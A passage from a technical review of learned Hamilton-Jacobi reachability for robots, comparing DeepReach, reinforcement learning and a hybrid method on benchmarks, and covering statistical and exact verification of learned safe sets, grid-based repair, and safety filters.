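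## Which approach learns the better safe set and controller?

In the direct comparisons published so far, training on the HJ equation has usually given a more accurate safe set than reinforcement learning, and a hybrid of the two has beaten both. Results for controllers are more mixed. Somil Bansal, one of DeepReach's two creators, co-wrote all three papers that report these comparisons, so the evidence comes mostly from the HJ-equation side.

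The largest comparison is in the September 2026 paper in which Feng and colleagues introduced their gradient-free hybrid method. They tested it against DeepReachMPC, which trains on the HJ residual and on labels from simulated control, and against two RL methods. They used the reach-avoid RL of Hsu and colleagues for the task with a goal, and they used ISAACS, which trains a controller against a learned adversary, for the other tasks.

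### How the hybrid trains

The hybrid takes its training target, the undiscounted safety Bellman equation, from RL and its backward order of training from DeepReach. In the longest benchmark, the horizon is 8 seconds and each step lasts 0.05 seconds. The program divides these 160 steps into 16 windows of half a second, and each window has its own value network and policy network. It trains the last window first, extending it backward step by step:

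1. For each sampled state, the program simulates one step with a control component at its upper limit and one with it at its lower limit, while the other components stay at a baseline. The limit that leads to the higher value becomes the "teacher action" for that component. For a disturbance, the program picks the lower value.
2. The policy network learns to reproduce the teacher actions by ordinary regression. Labels count for less where both limits lead to nearly the same value.
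3. The value network trains on two kinds of Bellman target in equal parts. One kind looks a single step ahead using the teacher actions. The other simulates the learned policy for up to five steps.
4. When a window is complete, the program simulates the learned policy from many states to the end of the window and corrects the value network against the results. States that the network wrongly labels safe get extra weight.
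5. The program freezes both networks. The frozen values then serve as the terminal condition for the preceding window.

When the car is 12 m from the wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s, 0.1 seconds of full braking leaves its value at 2 m, while coasting for the same time lowers it to 1 m, so the teacher action is to brake. The value network only has to rank these two outcomes correctly. Its gradient doesn't matter, so the hybrid can use ordinary ReLU networks instead of sine networks.

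Restricting the teacher to controls at their limits can make it perform worse, because in discrete time the best control may lie between those limits. For problems without a disturbance, Feng and colleagues prove that this performance loss disappears as the time steps get shorter, since switching rapidly between full braking and coasting has nearly the same effect as half braking. With longer steps, the performance loss can be large. They give the example of a system crossing a knife-edge ridge, where any full-strength action sends it over the side.

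### Results on the three benchmarks

Feng and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds and evaluated each measure on 100,000 samples. In the table, "verified safe" is the share of states still labelled safe after a statistical correction that allows at most 1% of them to fail.

| Benchmark | Measure | DeepReachMPC | RL | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow passage, 10 state variables | Successful runs | 2.5% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
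| | Labelled safe | 0% | 99.97% | 100% |
| | Verified safe | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Quadrotor and gate, 13 state variables | Successful runs | 0.63% | 0% | 4.82% |
| | Labelled safe | 2.06% | 67.67% | 3.73% |
| | Verified safe | 0% | 0% | 3.65% |
| Publisher-subscriber, 40 state variables | Mean squared error | 0.007 | 1.717 | 0.006 |
| Publisher-subscriber, 80 state variables | Mean squared error | 0.026 | 5.886 | 0.023 |

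The narrow passage task, which Bansal and Tomlin used to demonstrate DeepReach, has two cars and a stranded vehicle. One car has to give way several seconds before the two would meet. In this test the cars start at opposite ends of the road, at low speed and facing their goals, so every starting state is safe. DeepReachMPC labelled them all unsafe. The RL method labelled almost all of them safe, but its controller failed from 96.5% of them.

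The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that started from a state the method labelled safe. The test set for this task has no unsafe states, so the rate doesn't measure how well a method recognizes danger. The hybrid correctly labelled every starting state safe, so all its failures count as false positives and its rate is 100%. It failed in only 286 of 100,000 runs, because of errors in its controller. The RL method has almost the same rate, 99.97%, but failed about 96,500 times. DeepReachMPC's rate is 0% because it never labelled any state safe.

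Over the entire state space, including states where the car faces the wrong way or is heading for an obstacle at speed, the hybrid's controller succeeded from 5.32% of states, and 3.76% were verified safe. The RL method labelled 13.19% of this space safe, but none of that could be verified.

The hybrid's 4.82% on the quadrotor also reflects the test, which starts the drone from random states, and no controller could succeed from most of them. The drone has to fly through an opening one metre square while keeping its vertical speed below 2 m/s. For example, a drone that starts on its side, with no vertical speed or rotation, needs about 0.6 seconds to turn upright at its maximum angular acceleration, but it is falling faster than 2 m/s after about a quarter of a second.

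No exact solution exists for this problem, so Feng and colleagues compared the hybrid with two planners that search for a safe control sequence by simulation. The planner built into DeepReachMPC succeeded from 0.3% of states and a carefully tuned alternative from 2.1%. The hybrid's 4.82% is higher than both, but their results aren't an upper limit, and a better controller might save more. The hybrid also labelled about a fifth of the states its controller kept safe as unsafe. The RL method's error was much more dangerous, because it labelled two-thirds of all states safe but its controller kept none of them safe.

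The publisher-subscriber system has an exact solution, so the learned values can be checked directly. At 80 dimensions, the hybrid and DeepReachMPC are effectively tied, since the difference between their errors is smaller than the hybrid's variation between seeds. RL's error is over 200 times as large. This system has 79 separate controls. DeepReachMPC computes the best setting of each from the gradient and the hybrid tests each one separately, but an RL actor has to learn all 79 from the critic's feedback.

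### Which parts of the hybrid matter

Feng and colleagues also tested the hybrid on the narrow passage with parts removed or replaced. The policy-gradient versions train the policy without a teacher, adjusting it directly to improve the outcome of simulated runs of up to one, three or five steps. This is closer to how an RL actor learns.

| Version of the hybrid | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 99.7% |
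| Policy gradient, 1 step | 92.2% |
| Policy gradient, up to 3 steps | 90.2% |
| Policy gradient, up to 5 steps | 80.8% |
| No extra weight on false positives | 85.5% |
| No correction at the end of each window | 65.6% |
| One network for the whole horizon | 9.3% |

The teacher makes training more reliable and faster. With it, the success rate varied by 0.18 percentage points between seeds, compared with 4 to 7 points for the policy-gradient versions, and training took 81 minutes rather than 97 to 211. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the weak signal from a score that depends only on the worst moment of a run.

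But the windows matter far more than the teacher. An RL-style actor inside the windows still succeeded in 81% to 92% of runs, while the teacher with a single network succeeded in 9.3%. Much of the RL baseline's failure on this task may therefore come from learning a long horizon with one network and no fixed values to build on, rather than from how it trains the actor. DeepReachMPC also uses a single network. Feng and colleagues did not test either baseline with windows, so their results don't show how much of the gap would remain.

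The success rate varied irregularly with the length of the time step: 82% at 0.025 seconds, 99.7% at 0.05, 93.5% at 0.075, and over 99.9% at 0.125 and 0.15. Very short steps make the teacher unreliable because different actions lead to nearly equal values. For the car at 12 m, braking and coasting lead to values 1 m apart after 0.1 seconds but only 0.1 m apart after 0.01 seconds, so a network error of 0.1 m can reverse their ranking. At 0.3 seconds the controller still succeeded in 79% of runs, but the value network labelled every starting state unsafe.

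### How far to trust these results

Feng and colleagues ran the baselines' official code but did the tuning themselves. They also chose the three problems, two of which come from earlier papers on DeepReach and its extensions. This choice might explain some of DeepReachMPC's advantage over RL on the publisher-subscriber system, but it can't explain why DeepReachMPC did so badly on the narrow passage.

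None of the three benchmarks includes a disturbance. ISAACS is designed to train a controller against an adversary, and one of the main advantages claimed for the hybrid is that it avoids the instability of such training, so the comparison leaves out the case where the two differ most. Feng and colleagues tested the hybrid on two games with an opponent, but compared it with other baselines. In a four-dimensional collision game, the hybrid produced 206 false positives in 20,000 runs, compared with 1,569 for a grid solver affected by numerical artefacts. In a ten-dimensional game, the hybrid's two pursuers caught an evader controlled by a sampling planner in 88% of runs. Planner-controlled pursuers caught it in 36%, but they didn't coordinate with each other.

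The comparison also depends on which states are used for training and testing. RL usually trains on states that its policies visit, so testing it on states drawn uniformly from the whole space, as in the quadrotor problem, puts it at a disadvantage. Those states include tumbling drones, although few flights start that way. The narrow-passage test is fairer in this respect because it starts from ordinary traffic situations, but RL failed there too. The hybrid concentrates its training where mistakes are likely, with only 30% of its samples drawn uniformly and 40% near the current estimate of the safe set's boundary.

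Training took about one hour for the hybrid, four to five for DeepReachMPC and six for RL. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the hybrid's speed advantage to JAX, a software library for fast numerical computing, so these times are weak evidence about the methods themselves.

### Other head-to-head tests

A 2024 experiment by Chilakamarri and colleagues comes closer to isolating the training objective. They tested four methods on a sliding car with six state variables and a simulated four-legged robot, treating both as black boxes. Two methods trained on the HJ residual. One of these used a second network to predict the Hamiltonian H from simulated steps, and the other found H by trying only the limits of each control. The remaining two minimized the Bellman error, one with a discount and one without. All four used a sine network of the same size for the value function. The table gives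 the share of states each method had to treat as unsafe after statistical correction, so lower is better.

| System and required safety level | HJ, learned Hamiltonian | HJ, control limits only | Bellman, no discount | Bellman, discounted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car, 99% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Car, 99.9% | 4.3% | 10.3% | 7.4% | 8.5% |
| Four-legged robot, 99% | 6.9% | 17.0% | 14.5% | 12.3% |
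| Four-legged robot, 99.9% | 8.4% | 34.0% | 34.3% | 30.8% |

The learned Hamiltonian had the best result in every row, and training took 1.5 to 2.5 hours, compared with 7 to 9.5 for the Bellman methods. But in every row, the discounted Bellman method beat the HJ method that tried only the control limits. For the car, the likely reason is that the Bellman methods searched a grid of 36 control combinations that included intermediate values. Full braking combined with full steering makes the tyres slide, so the best control often lies between the limits. The hybrid's teacher tries only the limits and could have the same problem on such a car.

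Longer time steps might also have improved the Bellman methods' results on the car. They used steps of 0.002 seconds, or 750 steps over the 1.5-second horizon. With such short steps, even a badly wrong value function has a small Bellman error.

Teoh and colleagues compared MADR, the adversarial version of DeepReach, with ISAACS on problems with an opponent or a disturbance. On a 13-dimensional quadrotor in wind, the safe rate over 100,000 trajectories was 98.9% for MADR and 86.6% for ISAACS. In the six-dimensional pursuit game, plain DeepReach produced an unsafe set that was too small, and the set from ISAACS was far smaller still. The ISAACS set filled 0.37% of the region examined, compared with 7.51% for the true set, so ISAACS missed at least 95% of the unsafe states.

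But ISAACS had a better controller than plain DeepReach. The pursuer from the grid solution caught the ISAACS evader in 60% of games and the DeepReach evader in 71%. The ISAACS evader also did better against each of the four learned pursuers, and the ISAACS pursuer caught every type of evader more often than the DeepReach pursuer did. The MADR evader was better than both the ISAACS and DeepReach evaders.

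A method can learn a poor safe set and still learn a useful controller. If a critic's values were all 1 m too high, the actions would still rank in the same order and the controller would not change, but most unsafe states would be classified as safe. A safety filter that relied on the sign of those values would intervene too late or not at all.

Teoh and colleagues gave every learned method a three-layer sine network and the same number of training iterations. This may put RL at a disadvantage, because the network design comes from DeepReach and RL often needs far more training steps. In the original ISAACS paper, the critic was too pessimistic on a five-dimensional race car, whereas in this comparison it was too optimistic. The size and direction of an RL critic's errors evidently depend heavily on the problem and the training settings.

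Studies from other groups test either self-supervised learning or RL, but not both. *ConDR*, from researchers at Vanderbilt and Ulm, compares a new variant with DeepReach and MADR on four systems with 3 to 13 state variables. The variant's loss pushes the residual toward the cautious side, which the paper presents as a correction to DeepReach's training objective. In every setting, the variant had the lowest rates of collisions and of unsafe states labelled safe. The paper doesn't test RL.

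On the RL side, *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with two RL methods that use a safety value, one that uses a penalty, and a filter based on a simplified robot model, but not with DeepReach. RL researchers have not yet published a test that would balance the three papers above.

### Which problems suit which approach

RL's clearest advantage is that it doesn't need a model, as Ganai and colleagues argue in their survey. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) goes further and describes RL-based reachability as the only known scalable method that needs no model and approximates the largest possible safe set.

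This claim needs a qualification, because Chilakamarri and colleagues trained on the HJ residual for the four-legged robot using only a simulator. The equation-based approach can therefore be used with any simulator that can start from any state, but not with only recordings from a real machine.

Contact with the ground or with objects also favours RL. Zhang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk while keeping every part of its body out of a protected region around a person. In simulation, it stayed out in 99.95% of cases and kept 97% of the task reward it earned without the safety filter. Joint angles and speeds alone make up 58 state variables, and choosing them all at random would usually put the robot's feet in the air or through the floor. A method that samples the whole state space would waste most of its samples on such states, whereas RL trains on the postures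 the robot gets into. Feng and colleagues name these wasted samples as a limitation of their hybrid and suggest collecting data from episodes instead.

The four-legged robot also makes contact with the ground, but a separate, pretrained controller moved its legs. The safety network handled only speed and turning commands and a compressed summary of the leg positions. The equation-based approach can still work when control can be divided this way.

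A long horizon is hard for both approaches when an early decision determines a much later outcome, as in the narrow passage. The hybrid's windows are the best remedy tested so far. The robot's total running time matters less. Teoh and colleagues trained networks for a pursuit game over a three-second horizon, by which time the true value had nearly stopped changing, and then used them in 500-second chases between real robots.

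DeepReach has more trouble with sharp-edged constraints than with high dimension. In their 2025 paper, Feng and colleagues report that DeepReachMPC learned more accurate sets than earlier methods on problems including a 13-dimensional quadrotor avoiding a pillar. On the quadrotor gate problem, which also has 13 state variables, the statistical test verified none of the states that DeepReachMPC labelled safe. The gate problem combines the corners of the opening with limits on every velocity, and the sine network produced ripples in the learned value near the edges. RL's training target does not need the value's gradient with respect to the state, but RL failed at the gate too, so avoiding that gradient is not enough. DeepReachMPC did very well on the 80-dimensional network, which has a simple, smooth structure.

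Better sampling may help where the boundary is complicated. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) note that uniform samples rarely fall on trajectories that only just avoid failure, although these trajectories define the boundary of the safe set. They touch the failure set without entering it, so their velocity at the point of contact is tangent to the failure set's edge. The method searches for points where this happens under the best control, then simulates backward from them.

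For the braking car, the only such point is at the wall with zero speed. Tracing full braking backward in time from there gives d = v²/(2a), the entire boundary of the safe set. Dallas and colleagues applied the method to a racing car with eight state variables and added the resulting states to DeepReach's training data. Training converged faster, and the learned filter failed less often. The method requires known, differentiable dynamics, so it helps the equation-based approach where that approach already has an advantage.

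## What can be guaranteed about a learned safe set or controller?

A low training loss does not prove that a learned safe set is safe, because the loss is an average over sampled states and safety depends on the worst ones. Suppose a network's HJ residual is −2 m per second in a thin strip covering 0.5% of the state space, and zero everywhere else. The average size of the residual is 0.01 m per second. But a car that spends half a second in the strip loses 1 m of predicted margin, so it can hit the wall even if it started with a predicted margin of 0.9 m.

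Large errors tend to occur near the boundary of the safe set, where the true value function often has kinks and steep changes that networks fit badly. A robot with a safety filter also visits states near the boundary far more often than uniform sampling does.

Training can give large errors more weight by using an L^p loss, which averages the p-th power of the residual's size. The largest residuals dominate as p grows, and in the limit, called the sup norm, only the largest one counts. *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved that for a wide class of control equations related to the HJ equation, a low loss ensures an accurate solution only if p is large enough. According to the survey *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (2024), there is a counterexample for every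 p up to a quarter of the number of dimensions, so in eight or more dimensions a function can have a tiny mean squared residual (p = 2) and still be arbitrarily far from the true solution. These results concern second-order equations, which describe systems with random noise, so they suggest a risk for reachability but don't prove that the same failure occurs there.

### What the convergence theorem proves

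*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proves that, for DeepReach with a sup-norm loss, the network's value converges uniformly to the true value if the largest residual and the largest error in the terminal condition both go to zero. Uniform convergence means that the largest error in the value anywhere in a bounded region also goes to zero. A companion theorem shows that networks with an arbitrarily small loss exist.

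The theorem assumes that the controls, disturbances and velocities are bounded and that optimal trajectories stay in a bounded region. It also assumes that the HJ equation has a classical solution, meaning one with a continuous gradient everywhere, so the solution can't have creases. Head-on encounters in the two-vehicle pursuit game should produce a crease, as with the car and the post, though Hofgard does not consider the assumption a problem for this game. A pretrained DeepReach network also did poorly on head-on encounters in Hofgard's tests.

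The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a particular loss value does not imply a bound on the error. It also does not guarantee that training will reach zero loss. A program can only estimate the largest residual from samples, which may miss a thin strip of states where the residual is large. The sup-norm loss still helped in practice. Hofgard fine-tuned a network that had trained for about 16 hours on the usual loss, and five minutes on the largest residuals noticeably reduced its maximum error.

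### Testing a set with simulated runs

Sampling cannot find the worst error, but it can bound how often the controller fails. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use this to attach a statistical guarantee to a learned safe set:

1. They choose a level δ and let S be the set of states whose learned value is at least δ.
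2. They draw N states independently from S and simulate the learned controller from each one.
3. They count the failures, k.
4. They choose a small number β and find the smallest ε that satisfies

sum from i = 0 to k of [ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ] ≤ β

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The violation rate ε is an upper bound on the unsafe share of S. The confidence 1 − β refers to the draw of test states. An unlucky draw can make a bad set look good, and β limits the probability of that.

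If no tests fail, the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)^N. For example, if at least 1% of S were unsafe, all N tests would succeed with probability at most 0.99^N. So if they all succeed, the failure rate is below 1% with confidence 1 − 0.99^N.

| Tests, all successful | Confidence that the failure rate is below 1% |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% |
| 299 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |
| 3,666 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ |

Lowering the bound on the failure rate takes many more additional tests than raising the confidence. Showing a rate below 0.01% at the last confidence level takes about 368,000 tests. The method still works if some tests fail, but the bound is higher. With 1,000 tests and 99% confidence, it is 0.46% if none fail and about 1.3% if five do. The same formula applies to a controller without a value function, so it also gives 0.46% for the 1,000 successful runs that Xu and colleagues recorded on each route.

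### Choosing the level δ

If the learned value were exact, δ could be zero. To make S completely safe, δ has to exceed the highest learned value of any state from which the controller fails. Lin and Bansal's earlier paper, *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), estimated this level from samples. But a single failing state whose learned value is far too high can raise δ enough to remove a large part of the safe set. The method also could only certify sets with no observed failures.

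In the newer method, lowering δ enlarges S but usually lets in more failures, which raises ε. The verified volume is the share of the state space that S fills at the lowest δ that still meets the target for ε. The recovered volumes in the earlier comparisons of DeepReach variants are measures of this kind. In a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles, Lin and Bansal increased the verified volume from 56% to 81% by accepting a guarantee of 99.974% instead of 99.999%.

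The formula assumes that the researcher fixes S before drawing the test states. A researcher who tries many levels on the same samples and keeps the largest set that passes will favour levels that passed by luck. To avoid this, the researcher can choose δ on one batch of samples and test it on a fresh batch, or list the candidate levels in advance and divide β by their number. For 100 levels and an overall confidence of 95%, dividing β raises the required number of failure-free tests from 299 to 757. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, so a million candidate levels would leave a total error probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰.

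Scenario optimization handles the choice of δ directly. It replaces a condition that should hold in every case with one that holds in a random sample, and bounds how often new cases violate it. Suppose a program samples N states at random from the whole state space and sets δ to the highest learned value among those that fail. More than 1% of the space can be both unsafe and above δ only if every sample missed the highest-valued failing states that together fill 1% of the space, which has probability 0.99^N. This is the same formula as before, but the 1% is now a share of the whole space. If S fills a fifth of the space, up to 5% of S could be unsafe.

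Conformal prediction, a common way to measure uncertainty in machine learning, uses ranks instead. If we simulate N states and then one more, the last margin is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks. With k failures, the new state is therefore safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1), or 99.4% for five failures in 1,000. This probability is an average over possible test samples. For a guarantee about one particular sample, Lin and Bansal use a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1, which gives the same formula for ε. They prove that the standard form of conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimization.

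They also recovered more volume from the same controller by retraining the value network to predict the smallest margin that the controller achieves in simulation. In this retraining, overly cautious errors had a thousandth of the weight of optimistic ones. At a 99.99% safety level, this increased the verified volume from 78.2% to 80% for the three vehicles and from 33.4% to 36.6% for a six-dimensional rocket landing. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, the volume rose from zero to 19%.

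### What the statistical guarantee omits

The guarantee applies to states drawn at random from S and simulated with the same model. If the simulator assumes braking of 5 m/s² but the real car can only brake at 4 m/s², a car that starts 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s passes every simulated test but hits the wall in reality.

Disturbances cause a similar problem, because a simulated run tests only the disturbance it applies. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. A learned adversary is an imperfect substitute for the worst case. In the ISAACS experiments, testing against a learned adversary missed 12% of the states from which the controller would fail under the worst-case disturbance.

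The starting states may also differ from those in the test. Suppose 0.01% of S is unsafe, and all the unsafe states lie in a corner that makes up 0.1% of S. A delivery robot that always starts in that corner then fails in 10% of its runs. A moving robot also doesn't draw its states independently from S, and its task may repeatedly take it to the same unsafe states.

### Training toward the safe side

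A bound on the residual that holds at every state and time gives a deterministic guarantee. Suppose the learned value never exceeds the present margin l, equals l at the final time, and satisfies V_t + H ≥ −e everywhere, which means that it falls by at most e per second under the best control. *ConDR* proves that the learned value then exceeds the true value by at most e times the remaining time. With e = 0.1 m per second and five seconds left, every state with a learned value above 0.5 m is safe.

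The difficulty is proving that the bound holds everywhere. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses satisfiability solvers, which either prove that no state violates a formula or return a state that does. Each returned state becomes a new training example for the network.

To keep the violations small in the first place, ConDR trains V_t + H to stay at or above a small positive buffer b. The form of the network keeps V from exceeding l, as in Park and Tu's S2R.

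The exact solution of the buffered equation lies below the true value by at most b times the remaining time. For the car 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, with b = 0.1 m per second and five seconds left, the buffer lowers the value from 2 m to 1.5 m. If the loss penalized only values of V_t + H below b, the network could label every state unsafe, as it did in one test. A second term in the loss prevents this by pulling either V_t + H toward b or V toward l, whichever is closer.

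In a six-dimensional pursuit game, DeepReach labelled 1.23% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.06% for ConDR. But ConDR also labelled more of the safe states as unsafe, 0.65% compared with 0.32% for DeepReach. The largest system, a 13-dimensional quadrotor flying near an obstacle, crashed in 8.5% of runs without a filter, 8.1% with DeepReach's filter and 5.2% with ConDR's. The true safe set is unknown, so some runs may have started in states from which no controller could have avoided a crash.

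The buffer also keeps the function conservative when the model is inaccurate, as long as the error in H is no larger than b. When the researchers made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than in the model, collisions stayed roughly constant until the relative change in speed reached about b, and then increased.

These theorems apply to the exact solution or to a network whose residual has a proven bound. The trained networks still violated the required inequalities at 1% to 3% of sampled states, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach and MADR. The researchers estimated a bound that holds for 99% of samples, but this is not a formal certificate. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) also trains functions that stay below the true value. It represents obstacles as disks, and replacing two disks with one that covers both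 can only lower the value.

### Exact proofs for small networks

A set can also be proved safe without using the true value function. It is enough to show that the set contains no failure states and that, from any state in the set, one step of a fixed backup controller stays in the set. By induction, following that controller from any state in the set keeps the system safe forever.

For a small ReLU network, a mixed-integer solver can check both conditions at every state. Each check takes a lot of computation, so training should remove most violations before the solver runs. An earlier method by Yang and colleagues searches for violations by following gradients, which finds isolated states and can miss whole regions. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) search for regions instead. Their program tests sampled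 states and trains a collection of decision trees to separate violations from the rest. The trees divide the state space into boxes, and the program draws training examples from the boxes that contain violations. When it stops finding violations, it runs the exact solver and adds any that the solver finds to the training examples.

| System | State variables | Certified share, Yang's method | Certified share, enumeration | Time, Yang's method | Time, enumeration |
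| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 min | 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 min | 21 min |
| Small racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 150 min | 29 min |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 min | 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 min | 29 min |

The backup controller keeps some states safe, and the certified share is the percentage of those states that the certificate includes. A better controller might keep more states safe, but the certificate cannot include the additional ones. Enumeration was faster on every system, but it did not enlarge the certified set on the cart-pole, where boxes fit poorly around the curved regions that contain violations. On the robot arm, a version that sampled states uniformly produced no certificate within 5,000 iterations, while enumeration needed about 2,100.

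The value networks were much smaller than DeepReach's, with two layers of 32 units rather than three layers of 512. The proof also concerns a second neural network that imitates the system under the backup controller. It holds for the real system only if this network matches the system exactly inside the certified set, or if the verifier allows for the difference.

### Certifying controllers trained by RL

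An RL critic is a poor basis for a certificate because discounting shifts the boundary of the safe set and the network adds errors. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) proposes exact verification for networks that score state-action pairs. Because these networks score actions directly, the filter needs no dynamics model at run time.

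Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, change the value function and then certify the controller separately. For a task with a goal, their Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over u, min over d, of min{ l(s), max{ r(s), γ·V(s′) } }

The discount multiplies only the next value, so it never changes the sign. The update is a contraction, and for any γ below 1, the exact solution is positive precisely where the system can reach the goal safely, so γ can stay fixed during training.

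The value is also Lipschitz continuous (its slope is bounded) if γ·L < 1, where L is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. In one of the paper's examples, the state follows x′ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), with u between −1 and 1 and d between −0.5 and 0.5. The goal is to get below −1 without dropping to −2. From x = 0.5, full control against the worst disturbance leaves the state where it is, so success is possible only from below 0.5. The undiscounted value jumps at that point, while the discounted value falls smoothly to zero because reaching the goal takes longer as the start approaches 0.5. From 0.49, it takes about 500 steps, so at γ = 0.99 the value is already below 0.01. A network could easily get the sign of such a small value wrong, as with the other sign-preserving discounts.

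The certificate therefore doesn't rely on the learned value. The program simulates the controller once from a chosen state, without disturbance, and records its actions. It then bounds how far the system could drift from this trajectory if it repeated the same actions from any nearby start, under any allowed disturbance. If L is 1.05, the starts lie within 0.05 of the simulated one, and the disturbance adds up to 0.01 per step, the drift is at most 0.32 after 15 steps and 0.88 after 30. If the simulated trajectory clears every obstacle and enters the goal by more than the drift bound, the program certifies every start in that neighbourhood.

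This bound grows quickly because the recorded actions cannot correct for drift. Li and colleagues also give a tighter version that uses second-order cone programs, a type of convex optimization, to find the worst state the system could reach. The computation needed for both versions grows only polynomially with the number of state variables and steps. Both ran about ten times per second on a 12-dimensional drone race and a 10-dimensional highway problem, looking 15 and 30 steps ahead.

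The drone's controller succeeded in 88.9% of simulated runs from states that the critic labelled successful, and the car's controller succeeded in 99.2%. Both succeeded in every run from the certified states. The drone's controller also succeeded on real drones from all 50 certified starts, not counting a few crashes that the researchers attributed to weak batteries or motion-tracking failures, neither of which the certificate's model included.

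### Repairing a value function

When a learned set fails verification, retraining is not the only option. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, copy the learned function onto a grid and continue with ordinary HJ updates. Their method RefineCBF repeats

V_new(x) = min{ l(x), V(x) + Δ·H(x) }

where Δ is a short time step. If the updates converge, the result is a valid safe set. They can also add states that the network wrongly rejected, but they may add unsafe states along the way. A more cautious variant first allows only decreases, until the set is safe, and then lets it grow.

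HJ-Patch saves work by updating only the part of the grid where the boundary is wrong:

1. It marks the grid points where the learned value is close to zero.
2. It applies V_new = V + Δ·min{0, H} at those points, so values can fall but never rise.
3. It keeps the points whose values fell, adds their neighbours, and drops any that are no longer near the boundary.
4. It stops when no points are left.

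For the car, the optimistic guess V = d − v²/16 puts the boundary at 6.25 m when the speed is 10 m/s. Even under full braking, this value falls at 3.75 m per second, so an update with Δ = 0.1 seconds lowers it by 0.375 m. The boundary keeps moving outward until it reaches 10 m, where full braking holds the value steady. HJ-Patch finds the largest part of the original set in which the system can stay, so it cannot recover safe states that the network left out.

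Both methods can run while the robot operates, for example when it detects a new obstacle. In a simulation with a four-variable ground robot, the value function updated one to three times per second, while the controller ran 50 times per second. HJ-Patch avoided collisions in nine of ten runs on an ordinary processor, and a communication delay may explain the one failure. RefineCBF needed a graphics card to run fast enough, and recomputing the safe set from scratch was too slow.

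With HJ-Patch and the cautious variant of RefineCBF, no update increases the number of unsafe states labelled safe, as long as the environment stays the same. This doesn't protect a robot already in a state that a new obstacle has made unsafe, and the filter may use an outdated boundary until the updates account for the change. The grid also limits these methods to about six state variables, so they cannot repair most of the networks that were trained because the system had too many dimensions for a grid.

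### Which guarantee fits which method

| Guarantee | Suits | Most state variables tested | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bound on the HJ residual | Self-supervised | 13, with a sampled bound | Known dynamics and a differentiable value network |
| Statistical test | Both | 13 | A simulator that can start from any state in the set |
| Drift bound around a simulated run | Mainly RL | 12 | A model and bounds on how it stretches differences |
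| Exact check of a small network | Both | 6 | Small ReLU networks for the value and the dynamics |
| Repair on a grid | Both | About 6 at most | Known dynamics |

Residual bounds suit self-supervised solutions because training already computes V_t and H, and the network can satisfy the terminal condition exactly. They don't work for a critic trained on Fisac's discounted equation, because proving that the critic solves that equation would certify the wrong safe-set boundary.

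For RL, it makes more sense to certify the controller than the critic. Statistical tests and drift bounds depend only on the controller's behavior, so an inaccurate critic shrinks the certified safe set but does not invalidate the result. The same tests work for a controller derived from the gradient of DeepReach's value function. They also cover errors from acting in discrete steps, which a bound on the continuous-time equation leaves out. The certified forward sets described earlier also apply to any controller network that the verifier can handle.

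RL can train a controller without a model, but every deterministic guarantee here requires one. If a controller was trained on a real machine and no trustworthy simulator exists, the only option is to test it on the machine itself. Showing a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence would then take 299 physical runs without a failure.

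## How are learned safe sets used on running robots?

Most robots have a task controller that does not account for the safe set. It may be a racing planner, a policy trained on demonstrations, or a person with a joystick. At every control step, a safety filter checks the controller's proposed action against the learned safety value and either passes it on or replaces it.

### Switching and smooth filters

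The simplest filter predicts the next state x′ under the task controller's action and then applies a switching rule:

- If V(x′) > ε, the robot carries out the task action.
- Otherwise, it carries out the safe control.

Designers usually set the threshold ε slightly above zero to allow for errors and delays.

A smoother rule limits how fast the value may fall. Of all the actions that satisfy

V(x′) ≥ α·V(x), with α at least 0 and below 1,

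the filter picks the one closest to the task action. Control engineers call V a discrete-time control barrier function if such an action always exists and V is positive only outside the failure set. The exact safety value meets the condition throughout the safe set, because the safe control keeps it from falling.

In this example, the car is 12 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and has a value of 2 m. The table shows one 0.1-second step with ε = 0 and α = 0.9, so the smooth rule requires the next value to be at least 1.8 m.

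| Proposed action | Next value | Switching rule | Smooth rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coast | 1.00 m | Allows it | Brakes at about 4 m/s² |
| Brake at 2.5 m/s² | 1.51 m | Allows it | Brakes at about 4 m/s² |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 2.00 m | Allows it | Allows it |

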